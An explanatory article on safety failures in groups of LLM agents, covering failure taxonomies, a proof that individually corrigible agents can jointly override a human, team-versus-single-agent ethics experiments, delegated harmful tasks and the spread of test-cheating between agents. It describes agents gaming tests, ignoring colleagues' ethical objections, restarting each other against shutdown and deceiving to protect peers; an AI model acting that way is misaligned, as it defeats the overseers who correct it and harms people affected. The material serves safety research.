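# Safety failures in groups of LLM agents: how misbehaviour spreads, and how far fixed rules and later detection can stop it

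## What are multi-agent LLM systems, and what counts as a safety failure in one?

A multi-agent LLM system consists of two or more AI agents that run on large language models (LLMs) and read one another's output or act on the same environment. An LLM is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it write prose, computer code and instructions. Developers turn an LLM into an agent by giving it a goal, tools and the ability to act over many steps. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an overview of the field, lists insurance claims, fraud detection, medical diagnosis and software engineering among the current uses of groups of agents.

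Safety research has mostly dealt with one system at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation, observes that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."

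### Agents and the ways of joining them

Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a language model combined with software that turns the model's text into actions, feeds the results back to the model, connects it to tools and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Many agents follow a loop known as ReAct, in which the model reasons about its situation, acts, and observes the result. For example, an agent repairing a program might read an error message, edit a file, run the program, and repeat these steps until the program works. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, and they make no claim about human-like thought.

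An agent can choose its next step, unlike an LLM workflow, in which a developer has fixed the order of the model calls beforehand. The distinction is less sharp for safety, because an early error can also spread through a workflow.

In an orchestrated system, one agent, the orchestrator, receives the whole task, divides it among sub-agents and assembles what they return. The sub-agents generally see only their own parts, so a poor division of the work affects all of them and is hard for any of them to notice. In a pipeline, each agent works on the previous agent's output. In a swarm, the agents are peers that exchange messages often, share one goal and divide the work without a central controller.

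Agents can also work side by side without a common task. A company's personnel, finance and IT departments may each run a long-lived agent with its own duties, and these agents have to find one another and negotiate where their work overlaps. One organisation still controls all of them. When agents serve different people, whom Hammond and colleagues call principals, no single operator can set the rules for every agent. Self-driving cars with different owners sharing a road are one example.

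Hammond and colleagues give three reasons for using several agents: some tasks have parts that must be done separately and at the same time, some are too complex for one agent, and a second agent may succeed where the first fails. The last reason is a safety benefit. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that several agents voting on a decision can correct the errors of any one of them, although this works only if they do not all make the same error.

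### What passes between agents

An imaginary software team shows the traffic inside such a system. A shop asks for a checkout page that accepts discount codes. An orchestrator divides the job among a coding agent, a testing agent and a review agent, and four kinds of material then pass between them:

- **Messages.** The orchestrator sends the coding agent a written assignment, and the coding agent replies when it has finished.
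- **Files.** The coding agent saves its work in a common code library. The testing agent opens it there and adds the test results.
- **Memory.** The testing agent leaves a note for later jobs, for instance that one payment test fails at random and is safe to ignore.
- **Approvals.** The review agent marks the change as ready, and a release tool then publishes it to customers.

Mistakes spread further through some channels than others. A message between two agents reaches one recipient, but a file or memory note remains, and every agent that opens it later may treat it as fact. If the note about the payment test is wrong, the team will go on ignoring a real fault. An approval carries the least information of the four because it leaves out the reasons for the decision, so the release tool handles a careless review the same way as a careful one.

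### How widely organisations use them

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare. By the summer of 2026, a minority of large businesses were using them. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), a survey of more than 500 US business and IT leaders, 15% said their organisations had scaled up orchestrated multi-agent systems across several functions. Deloitte adds that many of these organisations limit them to low-risk work. Agents of any kind are more common. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, compared with 22% of those from smaller companies.

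Vendors' figures suggest faster growth. According to Digitalisation World's *Enterprise AI*, the data company Databricks recorded a 327% rise in multi-agent use on its platform over four months of 2025, in data from more than 20,000 organisations. Without a starting level, this rate gives little indication of total use. Techzine's *Multi-agent systems set to dominate IT environments in 2026* reports, also from Databricks data, that the most popular type is the supervisor agent, which directs and monitors other agents.

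Many agents still need a person to step in as they work. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). According to a summary of their results in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of production agents run for at most ten steps before a person has to intervene. Some firms have since grown more cautious about removing that person. In VentureBeat's August survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents, 56% of respondents already let some changes to live systems go through on automated checks alone, or were preparing to allow this within a year, down from 75% in July (Plumb, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, 2026). The drop may partly reflect who answered, but more than half is still a large share for a step that removes human review.

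### Four kinds of failure

When the discount-code project goes wrong, the cause may be any of four things that people often confuse.

A **failure of skill** is a mistake made while pursuing the intended goal, as when the testing agent misreads a result and reports a pass. **Misalignment** is behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. For example, the coding agent could repair a fault but instead alters the test until the faulty code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking: the agent earns its score by exploiting how its work is graded. An **outside attack** starts with a third party, such as someone who plants instructions in a document that the coding agent will read. The last kind is a **harm that arises only from interaction**, where each agent does its own part acceptably but the combined result is bad.

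Hammond and colleagues produced interaction harm in a small driving experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to make way for emergency vehicles by moving to the right, following the US convention, and another to move to the left, following the convention they ascribe to India. GPT-4 Vision described the road scenes to both. A pair of base models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. Each specialised model followed a rule that works when all drivers share it. The experimenters built the clash into the training, and the models are now several generations old, so the result shows that such a failure can happen but not how often it does.

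One incident can involve several of these kinds of failure. Reid and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a sales chart as "105K". A purchasing agent orders material for 105,000 units at rush prices, a planning agent rearranges the factory and books overtime, and a logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks. The first error is a failure of skill, which an agent better at reading charts would have avoided. The loss is so large because the other three agents accept the number without checking it, and improving the forecasting agent would not fix that weakness.

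A bug or other fault counts as a safety failure only when its outcome harms someone or takes the system outside the limits its operators set, whichever of the four causes lies behind it. Hammond and colleagues exclude from multi-agent risks any risk that could arise in essentially the same way from a single AI system. By that standard, a coding agent's cheating on its own test is a multi-agent failure only if it changes what the testing or review agent does.

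### Fixed rules and later detection

Operators commonly rely on two kinds of safeguard. A **static constraint** is a rule that operators set before the agents run and leave unchanged while they interact. In the software team, a permission list might keep the coding agent out of the live payment database, and an instruction in every agent's prompt might forbid changes to the test files. **Post-hoc detection** finds misbehaviour from outputs or logs after an agent has acted. A person or another model might read the day's messages each night for signs of tampering, or an auditor might run the published code against tests that the agents never saw.

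Human approval falls between static constraints and later detection. A reviewer looks at each case before the action is taken, but a static rule usually decides which cases reach the reviewer. Reid and colleagues illustrate this weakness with an invented retailer, where one agent is meant to keep goods in stock and another to keep cash free. The cash agent introduces a rule that any order above $10,000 needs the chief financial officer's approval, and the stock agent responds by splitting its orders into smaller ones that fall below the limit. Each order complies with the rule, but large purchases now go ahead without approval. A review of the purchase records would expose the pattern, but only after the company had lost its bulk discounts. Static constraints can also fail without any agent working around them, through constraint drift, in which a rule weakens as it passes through memory,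 messages and delegation.

### Two classifications of group failure

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. **Miscoordination** occurs when agents with the same objective fail to make their actions fit together, as in the driving experiment.

**Conflict** covers agents whose objectives differ but overlap. It is broader than the everyday word and includes any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could have done better without another doing worse. Suppose two agents need the same build server. If they take turns, each finishes within two hours; if both start at once, each needs five. Starting at once is conflict in this sense, even if neither agent is hostile, because taking turns would have left both better off. One of the paper's examples is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant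 in town so that its user can choose later.

**Collusion** is unwanted cooperation, usually secret and at someone else's expense. Price fixing between firms is the classic case. Intent may be hard to attribute to AI systems, and the line between explicit and tacit agreement may blur, since agents can communicate in ways very different from humans. Collusion matters for safety because many proposed safeguards rely on one model to check another. The review agent in the software team is useful only if it is willing to reject the coding agent's work.

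Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models become better at communicating and at reasoning about others, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse as models become more capable, because in those cases the agents' objectives diverge from the desired outcome. Waiting for better models is therefore a plausible answer only to miscoordination.

Seven risk factors can lead to any of the three failure modes: private information, network effects (small changes in the agents or their connections that alter the whole group), selection pressures in training and use, feedback loops between adapting systems, difficulty in making credible commitments, goals or abilities that emerge only in the group, and new security weaknesses.

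Reid and colleagues start from a narrower case, in which a single organisation controls every agent. They describe six failure modes that an operator might see, and illustrate each with a hypothetical example.

| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Agents accept a flawed input and build on it | The misread sales chart |
| Inter-agent communication failures | Meaning gets lost or changes between agents | A power-grid agent reports a substation as "stable", meaning out of danger but fragile; a publicity agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout |
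| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models share a blind spot | Five fraud-detection agents based on one model all miss the same scheme, and their agreement looks like confidence |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce an error instead of challenging it | A planning panel falls in behind one agent's preference for social media and drops better sales channels |
| Deficient theory of mind | Agents misjudge what others know or will do | One agent orders stock for a forecast surge in demand while another raises prices by 250% and kills the demand |
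| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents meet their own targets at the group's expense | The split purchase orders |

A system's exposure to each failure depends on how its agents are arranged. Reid and colleagues rate swarms as more exposed than orchestrated teams to conformity bias and deficient theory of mind, and they rate mixed motives as most serious where agents hold separate, lasting tasks. An organisation can use the list before deployment to decide what to test for. Reid and colleagues do not rank the six failures by severity or prescribe remedies, which they leave to those who know the particular system. Hammond and colleagues write for a wider audience of researchers and policymakers, and their scheme also covers markets, roads and armed forces, where no one controls all the agents.

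The two schemes overlap on mixed motive dynamics, for which Reid and colleagues cite Hammond and colleagues. Most of Reid and colleagues' other five categories fall under the incompetencies and vulnerabilities that Hammond and colleagues discuss with their risk factors. Neither scheme has a separate category for misalignment that spreads from one agent to the next. Hammond and colleagues leave the alignment of individual systems out of their scope. Reid and colleagues concentrate on unreliable agents because they judged that most of the risk to organisations came from too little capability rather than from deception. They made that judgement in July 2025, a year before a large group of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the model repository Hugging Face.

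## Why can a group of well-behaved agents behave badly?

Composition is the question of whether a group has a property that every agent in it has. Some properties do carry over. For example, if no agent in a group can reach the internet, the group can't either. But a group may not be willing to be shut down even if every agent in it is.

Suppose three agents keep a company's website running. Each one stops as soon as an operator tells it to. Each is also assigned to check on the others every minute and restart any that have stopped. If the operator stops the first agent, one of the others restarts it within a minute, and the same happens if the operator stops the second or third. No agent has disobeyed an order, yet the operator cannot shut the group down one agent at a time. Any one agent would appear fully obedient if tested alone, because it would have no teammates to restart.

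In this hypothetical example, the restarts come from an ordinary maintenance duty. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), an analysis of a multi-agent system for studying democratic debate, describes a stronger effect called peer-preservation, in which current models deceive and manipulate to protect other models from shutdown without being told to. The website agents would obstruct their operator even without this tendency.

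### A proof that corrigibility does not always compose

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people oversee, correct and stop it. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proved that a group of agents can be incorrigible even if each agent is corrigible on its own. It extended a one-agent model from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

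In the one-agent model, an agent can act, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Acting is worth u to both the agent and the person, and switching off is worth 0, but the agent has only an estimate of u. A person who knows u and never errs will approve the action when u is positive and switch the agent off when u is negative. Waiting therefore keeps the gains and avoids the losses, so it is the agent's best choice.

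People make mistakes, so the model lets the person sometimes choose wrongly. The person approves the action with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where a larger β means a more error-prone person. Suppose the agent's estimate of u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues show that the agent waits for the person's decision when μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β), and decides for itself outside that range. If σ and β are both 1, the limits are −0.5 and 0.5. An agent that expects a value of 0.48 therefore waits, while one that expects 0.6 acts, because the person's mistakes would do more harm than the person's knowledge would do good.

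The two-agent version also assumes that both agents answer to one person, who knows the true value of every outcome. The agents choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. Both receive the same payoff, but they may disagree about what it will be, and each knows what the other believes. The value of both acting depends only on what each action would be worth alone. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when the other agent is off. The pair is corrigible if both waiting is a Nash equilibrium (a set of choices that neither agent can improve on by changing only its own) and, in every equilibrium, neither agent would do better by acting or switching off than by waiting.

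In the paper's main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either campaign. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's to be worth −0.48, with σ and β set to 1. Each cell below shows agent 1's expected payoff, followed by agent 2's.

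| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

With agent 2 off, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), and the same is true of agent 2 with agent 1 off, so both are individually corrigible. But if both plan to wait, agent 1 expects 0.39 from waiting and 0.41 from launching, so it launches. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Agent 1 still prefers launching, because it now expects −0.10 from launching and −0.18 from waiting. Both agents override the manager, and both expect less than if they had waited together. This happens because an agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent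 expects to lose money.

This example depends on the manager being fallible. A manager who never erred would always pick the best outcome still available, so neither agent could gain by launching first. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give a second example, without a fallible manager, in which two national AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Each would consult its government if it were alone. But if one expects the other to act without consulting, acting is worth 3 to it and waiting is worth only 2. If both wait, each gets 6. Both acting and both waiting are stable outcomes, so what the systems do depends on what each expects of the other.

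A group of corrigible agents stays corrigible when the value of acting together is the sum of the separate values. The other agents' contributions then add the same amount to each of an agent's options, so they don't affect its choice, however many agents there are. Small departures from a sum remove this guarantee. Suppose that running both campaigns brings a fixed bonus of 0.15. If the other agent launches, an agent that expects 0.40 from its own campaign now expects its launch to add 0.55. That is above the limit of 0.5, so it no longer waits. An agent that expects 0.20 would still wait, so some groups can stay corrigible without the guarantee. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had already found particular cases in which designers can make a group corrigible by choosing what its agents believe.

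The proof concerns idealised agents that calculate expected payoffs, and LLM agents do not reliably behave that way. It shows that a group of well-behaved agents can behave badly, but not how often real teams do.

### One Claude agent compared with a team

The most direct experiment on real teams comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model, usually Claude Opus 4.1. The agents in a team had different roles, could communicate and shared one goal. In each task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one.

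In ten tasks, a client asks a simulated consultancy for a business proposal. Shen and colleagues based each scenario on a major enforcement action by a different US federal agency. One client is a regional bank that wants higher lending profits and has noticed that it earns most from poorer households and some minority communities. This case is based on Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending. The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns exchange emails, and a communication director writes the final proposal. To make the comparison fair, the experimenters gave the single agent the same list of roles and asked it to simulate the discussion before writing.

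The other two tasks were software projects. A project manager agent divided the work among coding agents, which had to get a colleague's approval for each part. One team built a news recommender that had to choose 50 articles with as many views as possible and little misinformation. The experimenters gave the false articles higher view counts on average, so avoiding misinformation tended to reduce total views. The other team wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so a cheaper policy risked missing more cases.

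The experimenters scored the software without relying on judgement, by running each program on data held back from the agents. They counted views and false articles for the recommender, and costs and missed cases for the sepsis program. For the consultancy, they had language models mark each proposal from 1 to 7 on two rubrics. The business rubric covered focus on the client's problem, innovation, practicality, savings, speed and value to the client. They adapted the ethics rubric from the constitution that Anthropic publishes as a standard for Claude's behaviour, and its eight parts included discrimination, privacy, and access to work and healthcare. To reduce any one model's bias towards its own style, they averaged the marks of seven models from several companies. "Misalignment" here therefore means departure from the developer's published standard, and Shen and colleagues do not claim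 to measure ethics more broadly.

On average, the teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agents. The bank task shows one of the widest differences. Shen and colleagues report in their summary that, with both scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed a financial health programme. The team proposed finding customers in low-income postal districts and offering them automatic refinancing, and added a plan for paperwork to satisfy regulators.

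Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the 7-point ethics scale. Some of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals received top marks for ethics. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal and the few proposals that abandoned the client's request, a gap of 2.27 points remained, so the removed responses explain only about 22% of the difference. For a client selling painkillers, for example, single agents averaged 5.16 and teams 3.42 even when both did the work.

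Model graders might have rewarded cautious wording instead of cautious plans. To check this, Shen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals on a four-level scale, based on what would happen if a company carried them out. The raters did not know whether a team or a single agent had written each proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings averaged 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents, compared with 0.42 and 0.85 from the models. People therefore also rated teams lower, but by a somewhat smaller margin. Only one person rated each proposal, so the check does not measure how much raters agree.

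### How a team loses sight of the safety goal

Shen and colleagues read the agents' transcripts and identified two mechanisms. The first is the division of the task. When a manager splits the work into parts, a requirement that applies to the whole job is lost if nobody writes it into the parts. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those assigned to search the web or project revenues simply did that work. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for unverified sources, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model alone.

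In one news team, an agent wrote documentation saying that the system would minimise misinformation, while another wrote ranking code that moved articles up the list when they looked more like misinformation. Of the articles the team recommended, 88% were false, compared with 20% for a single agent on the same task. The team's articles also drew more views, 4.1 million compared with 2.7 million. Neither agent seems to have intended this result. The faulty ranking may be a failure of skill, in the previous section's terms, that nobody caught, even though the outcome looks like a decision to put profit first.

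Second, objections have little effect. In the consultancy, some agents emailed ethical concerns to the others, who ignored the emails, left the objectors out of later messages and went ahead with the proposal. When an agent working alone refuses, the job ends, but a team can continue without a member that refuses. In other runs, agents added a warning to a harmful suggestion but kept the suggestion.

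Coding agents tended to defer to one another. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and then approved the work. In one news run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for a related pattern in people, where each member of a group does less to prevent a harm because someone else could prevent it. Shen and colleagues based the comparison on examples in transcripts. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with four of the same researchers, tested the comparison more systematically on five Claude models. In its version of the sepsis task, one manager divided the work among eight coding agents that could not message one another.

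A coding agent in such a team can leave a danger unfixed in two ways. It may never run the whole program on patient data, and so never see that the program misses sepsis cases, or it may see the problem and leave it alone because the fault is in another agent's part. Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model look for both patterns in the transcripts, and concluded that the two account for a substantial part of the gap. They also point out that staying within an assigned task is often good behaviour. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely because an agent that takes on extra work without permission can also cause harm. The failure arises when every agent stays within its task and no agent is responsible for the whole system.

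Changes to the team's instructions support this explanation. On the sepsis task, the most reliable change was to give one agent responsibility for overall safety, with permission to change anyone's files, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Extra reviews did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. If the teams had merely needed a reminder to care about safety, telling every agent should have worked about as well.

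### Whether better models close the gap

A simple explanation of the original results would be that Opus 4.1 was not aligned well enough. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety when acting as an agent. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller, but that alone does not show whether the new model had improved the way its agents work together. They used a regression to separate the possible causes:

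score = β₁ × (team) + β₂ × (Opus 4.5) + β₃ × (team and Opus 4.5)

Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits and 0 otherwise, and the calculation also allows for differences between the consultancy tasks. β₁ is the effect of using a team instead of a single agent with Opus 4.1. β₂ is the effect of giving a single agent the newer model, Opus 4.5. β₃ is how much the newer model changes the effect of working in a team, so the gap between teams and single agents with Opus 4.5 is β₁ + β₃. β₃ would be zero if the upgrade made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, and it would equal −β₁ if the upgrade removed the gap. The ethics results, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

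| Task | Team gap, Opus 4.1 (β₁) | Upgrade effect on a single agent (β₂) | Change in the gap (β₃) | Team gap, Opus 4.5 (β₁ + β₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.066 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | +0.024 | +0.147 | −0.007 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | +0.213 | 0.000 | −0.142 |

The consultancy and sepsis gaps almost disappeared, with the consultancy gap shrinking from −0.483 to −0.045. The upgrade had little effect on single agents in these two cases, so most of the improvement was specific to teams. The upgrade also removed most of the teams' business advantage, which fell from 0.550 to 0.062 in the consultancy. For the news recommender, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams equally, so the gap did not change. A news team running on Opus 4.5 still scored about 0.07 higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent, which shows that a team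 can improve even when the gap persists.

Later models do not continue the trend seen in the consultancy. Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 35 percentage points with Opus 4.6, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 59 with Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested. In a test group with 28 sepsis patients, 59 points amounts to 16 or 17 more missed cases. With Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6, the difference was 5 points or less. However, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on another task. The two studies organised their teams differently, so we can't tell from their figures whether Opus 4.6 was a step back from Opus 4.5. But the results are a reason not to rely on model upgrades to solve the problem.

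The layout of the team mattered less than the model. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents arranged in hierarchies, around a central agent, as equals or at random. None of these arrangements had a strong effect on the gap. The ethics score did fall as the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics rose.

### How far the result extends beyond Claude

Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap between single agents and teams in the two OpenAI models they tested. With GPT-4.1, single agents already had low ethics scores, as did teams, so teams had little room to score lower. GPT-5-mini had trouble working in a team and often failed to send emails in the required format. Because OpenAI does not train its models on Claude's constitution, Shen and colleagues also built a grader from OpenAI's published standard. With this grader, too, single agents and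 teams differed in only some scenarios, including by 1.4 points on the bank task and 0.3 on a company valuation. Both models were well behind the best available by 2026, so newer OpenAI models may behave differently.

*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request will carry it out when the request passes through another agent. Using models from six developers and 49 harmful tasks, such as intruding on a network, it compared a single agent with a principal agent that could pass instructions to a subordinate running on the same model. With a subordinate available, the share of tasks carried out in full rose from 31% to 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 14% to 63% for Qwen3-Max, from 22% to 37% for GPT-5 and from 24% to 29% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell from 20% to 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 24% to 20% for Kimi K2.5.

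Two features of the design make the increases hard to interpret. Ying and colleagues put the principal under pressure, such as a deadline, which the single agent did not face, so delegation was not the only difference. They also counted a task as fully executed when the subordinate completed the instruction it received, even if the principal had already removed the harmful part. GPT-5 passed on harmful instructions in only 2% of tasks by their count, so most of its 37% came from instructions that the grader had rated safe. Ying and colleagues take this as a sign that the principals often failed to remove all the harm when rewriting, but some of those instructions may have been harmless. The evidence for DeepSeek's increase is stronger, because its figures imply that in at least 53% of tasks the principal passed on the harmful intent and the subordinate carried out the instruction in full.

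Claude's improvement shows that delegation can also make a system safer, because a harmful request has to get past two agents that might refuse. This is consistent with the gap in the consultancy, because Ying and colleagues used openly harmful requests, which an agent can recognise from the text alone, while the harm in the consultancy and software tasks was often visible only in the plan as a whole.

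Shen and colleagues chose scenarios in which business and ethics conflict, so the size of the gap they found does not predict what a team would do on routine work. They claim only that there are realistic cases where a model meets its developer's standard when working alone but falls short of it when working in a team. The evidence supports that claim well for Opus 4.1, since the consultancy gap appears in both human and model ratings and the software results do not depend on graders.

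### What tests of single agents miss

Testing one agent at a time can show whether it refuses a harmful request or considers the people affected by a plan. It cannot show whether the agent's objection would reach the final product, whether the agent would check a colleague's work as carefully as its own, or how one agent's misbehaviour influences others, including how cheating spreads. Testing a team on one task only partly solves this, since Mythos Preview had the largest gap of its group on one task and the smallest on another.

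Few published safety tests cover groups. AI developers usually describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson reports finding only two examples of multi-agent testing in system cards as of 26 August 2026. One was a set of basic tests of what groups of agents can do, in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. The other was Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending businesses. The Claude Opus 5 tests measure a group's capabilities, so they don't show whether a team of cooperating agents keeps to the standards that each agent meets alone.

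## How does one agent's cheating spread to others?

Agents in a team build on one another's work, so one agent's cheating can become an example for the rest. Suppose the coding agent in the discount-code project writes code that passes a broken test but doesn't do what the customer needs. The code goes into the shared library with a note that it passed, and the next agent opens it before starting its own part. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on what the next agent does, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Most models that rarely cheated alone cheated far more often after seeing a teammate cheat, although one model never cheated at all.

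Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, preregistered each experiment, fixing its design, sample size and analysis before running it. The paper is a November 2026 preprint that has not yet passed peer review. Vaid discloses a stake in a start-up that builds multi-agent simulations of companies.

### A test that honest code fails

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters ordinary coding problems so that they can't be solved honestly, and Vaid used a set of them. In these problems, one expected answer in the tests contradicts the task description. For example, the description might imply that a function returns 2 for a certain input, while the altered test requires 3. Correct code fails such a test, so an agent that passes it has almost certainly cheated.

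Every agent's instructions forbade changing the tests, bypassing them, or writing code for particular test inputs. An agent that could not complete the task as specified had to write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the tests, or report the fault. A program flagged suspected cheating, and language models that did not know the experimental condition then checked the flagged cases.

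In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of the code that each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Most versions automatically labelled each entry "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Because one of those tests was wrong, code that cheated was labelled "accepted" and correct code was labelled "rejected".

Vaid counts 20,111 agents, but each is one session of a model in one round, and 16,129 of them ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The figures from Vaid below are for that model unless another is named.

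### Where the first cheats came from

When agents worked alone on problems with one faulty test, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, and 33% cheated in the first round (133 of 408), before the record held anything to copy. A later experiment traced the rise to one sentence in the team instructions, rather than to team membership. The sentence explained that a submission is labelled "accepted" when its code passes the visible tests. When given that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without the sentence. Team size also made little difference. With an empty record, 0 of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7, compared with 2 of 159 in teams of 256.

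The sentence did not permit cheating, and the same instructions prohibited it. An operator could easily write such a sentence as a plain description of how the system works. Zhong and colleagues had already found that wording can matter this much. On one set of impossible problems, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a loose prompt and in 1% under a prompt that told it to stop and report flawed tests. The 33% comes from one set of instructions, so it is a poor guide to how often teams cheat in general.

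### What a teammate's cheat changes

In the team experiment, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work in the record. However, agents were not randomly assigned to these two groups. Some problems probably lead to more cheating than others, and a team with a cheat on record was more likely to be working on one of those.

Vaid removed this difficulty in another experiment by planting the records. When the record contained no accepted cheat, 44% of agents cheated. With one, 96% did, and with three, all of them did. A single cheat raised the rate by 52 percentage points, which is a large effect but well short of the 90 points that the team experiment suggests. One accepted cheat also raised the rate in other OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 58% instead of 17%. In the first experiment,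 every agent that cheated wrote its own code rather than pasting what it found.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid doubts that it lacked the skill to cheat, since it identified the fault every time. The true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 4%, given only 84 cases, and Vaid tested no other Anthropic model. But the result shows that a capable agent can see a teammate's cheat without copying it.

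Pooling ten comparisons, Vaid estimates that an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119 (95% confidence interval 72 to 197). A second pooling method gives 63, but it drops any model that never cheated in either condition, which excludes Claude Opus 5.5.

### Permission or method

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. In the **permission** explanation, agents take the label as a sign that the system tolerates the cheat. In the **method** explanation, agents find code in the record that passes a test correct code cannot pass. The experiments below vary these two factors separately.

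| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, no sentence about acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Empty record, with the sentence | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A cheat with no label and no sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A cheat with its label but no sentence | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| A cheat with the sentence but no label | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| A cheat with both | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The second row supports permission, because those agents had no cheat to copy. In the third row, agents had no sign that the system approved, so the result supports method. However, an unlabelled cheat still shows what a teammate did, so social influence may have played some part in that result. Small differences between the rows are also unreliable because they come from three experiments. Together, the rows suggest that permission and method can each raise cheating considerably without the other.

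Withdrawing permission reduced copying but did not stop it. Vaid added a line to the accepted record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. After reading that line, 68% of agents still copied the code, down from 96%.

A reviewer that read the code also gave only partial protection. Another GPT-5.6 Luna agent judged each submission and approved 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 workers (34%) cheated after seeing the cheat in the record, nearly always marked "rejected". The workers ran on the same model as the reviewer, so it is unlikely that they copied the cheat because they failed to recognise it. The rejected code stayed visible, so workers could still copy it, and Vaid did not test whether deleting it would stop the spread.

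Other comparisons show that a teammate's name adds little. Showing single agents a working cheat with no named author raised the number that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing it to an accepted teammate made no further difference. When an accepted cheat appeared as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when it appeared as a teammate's.

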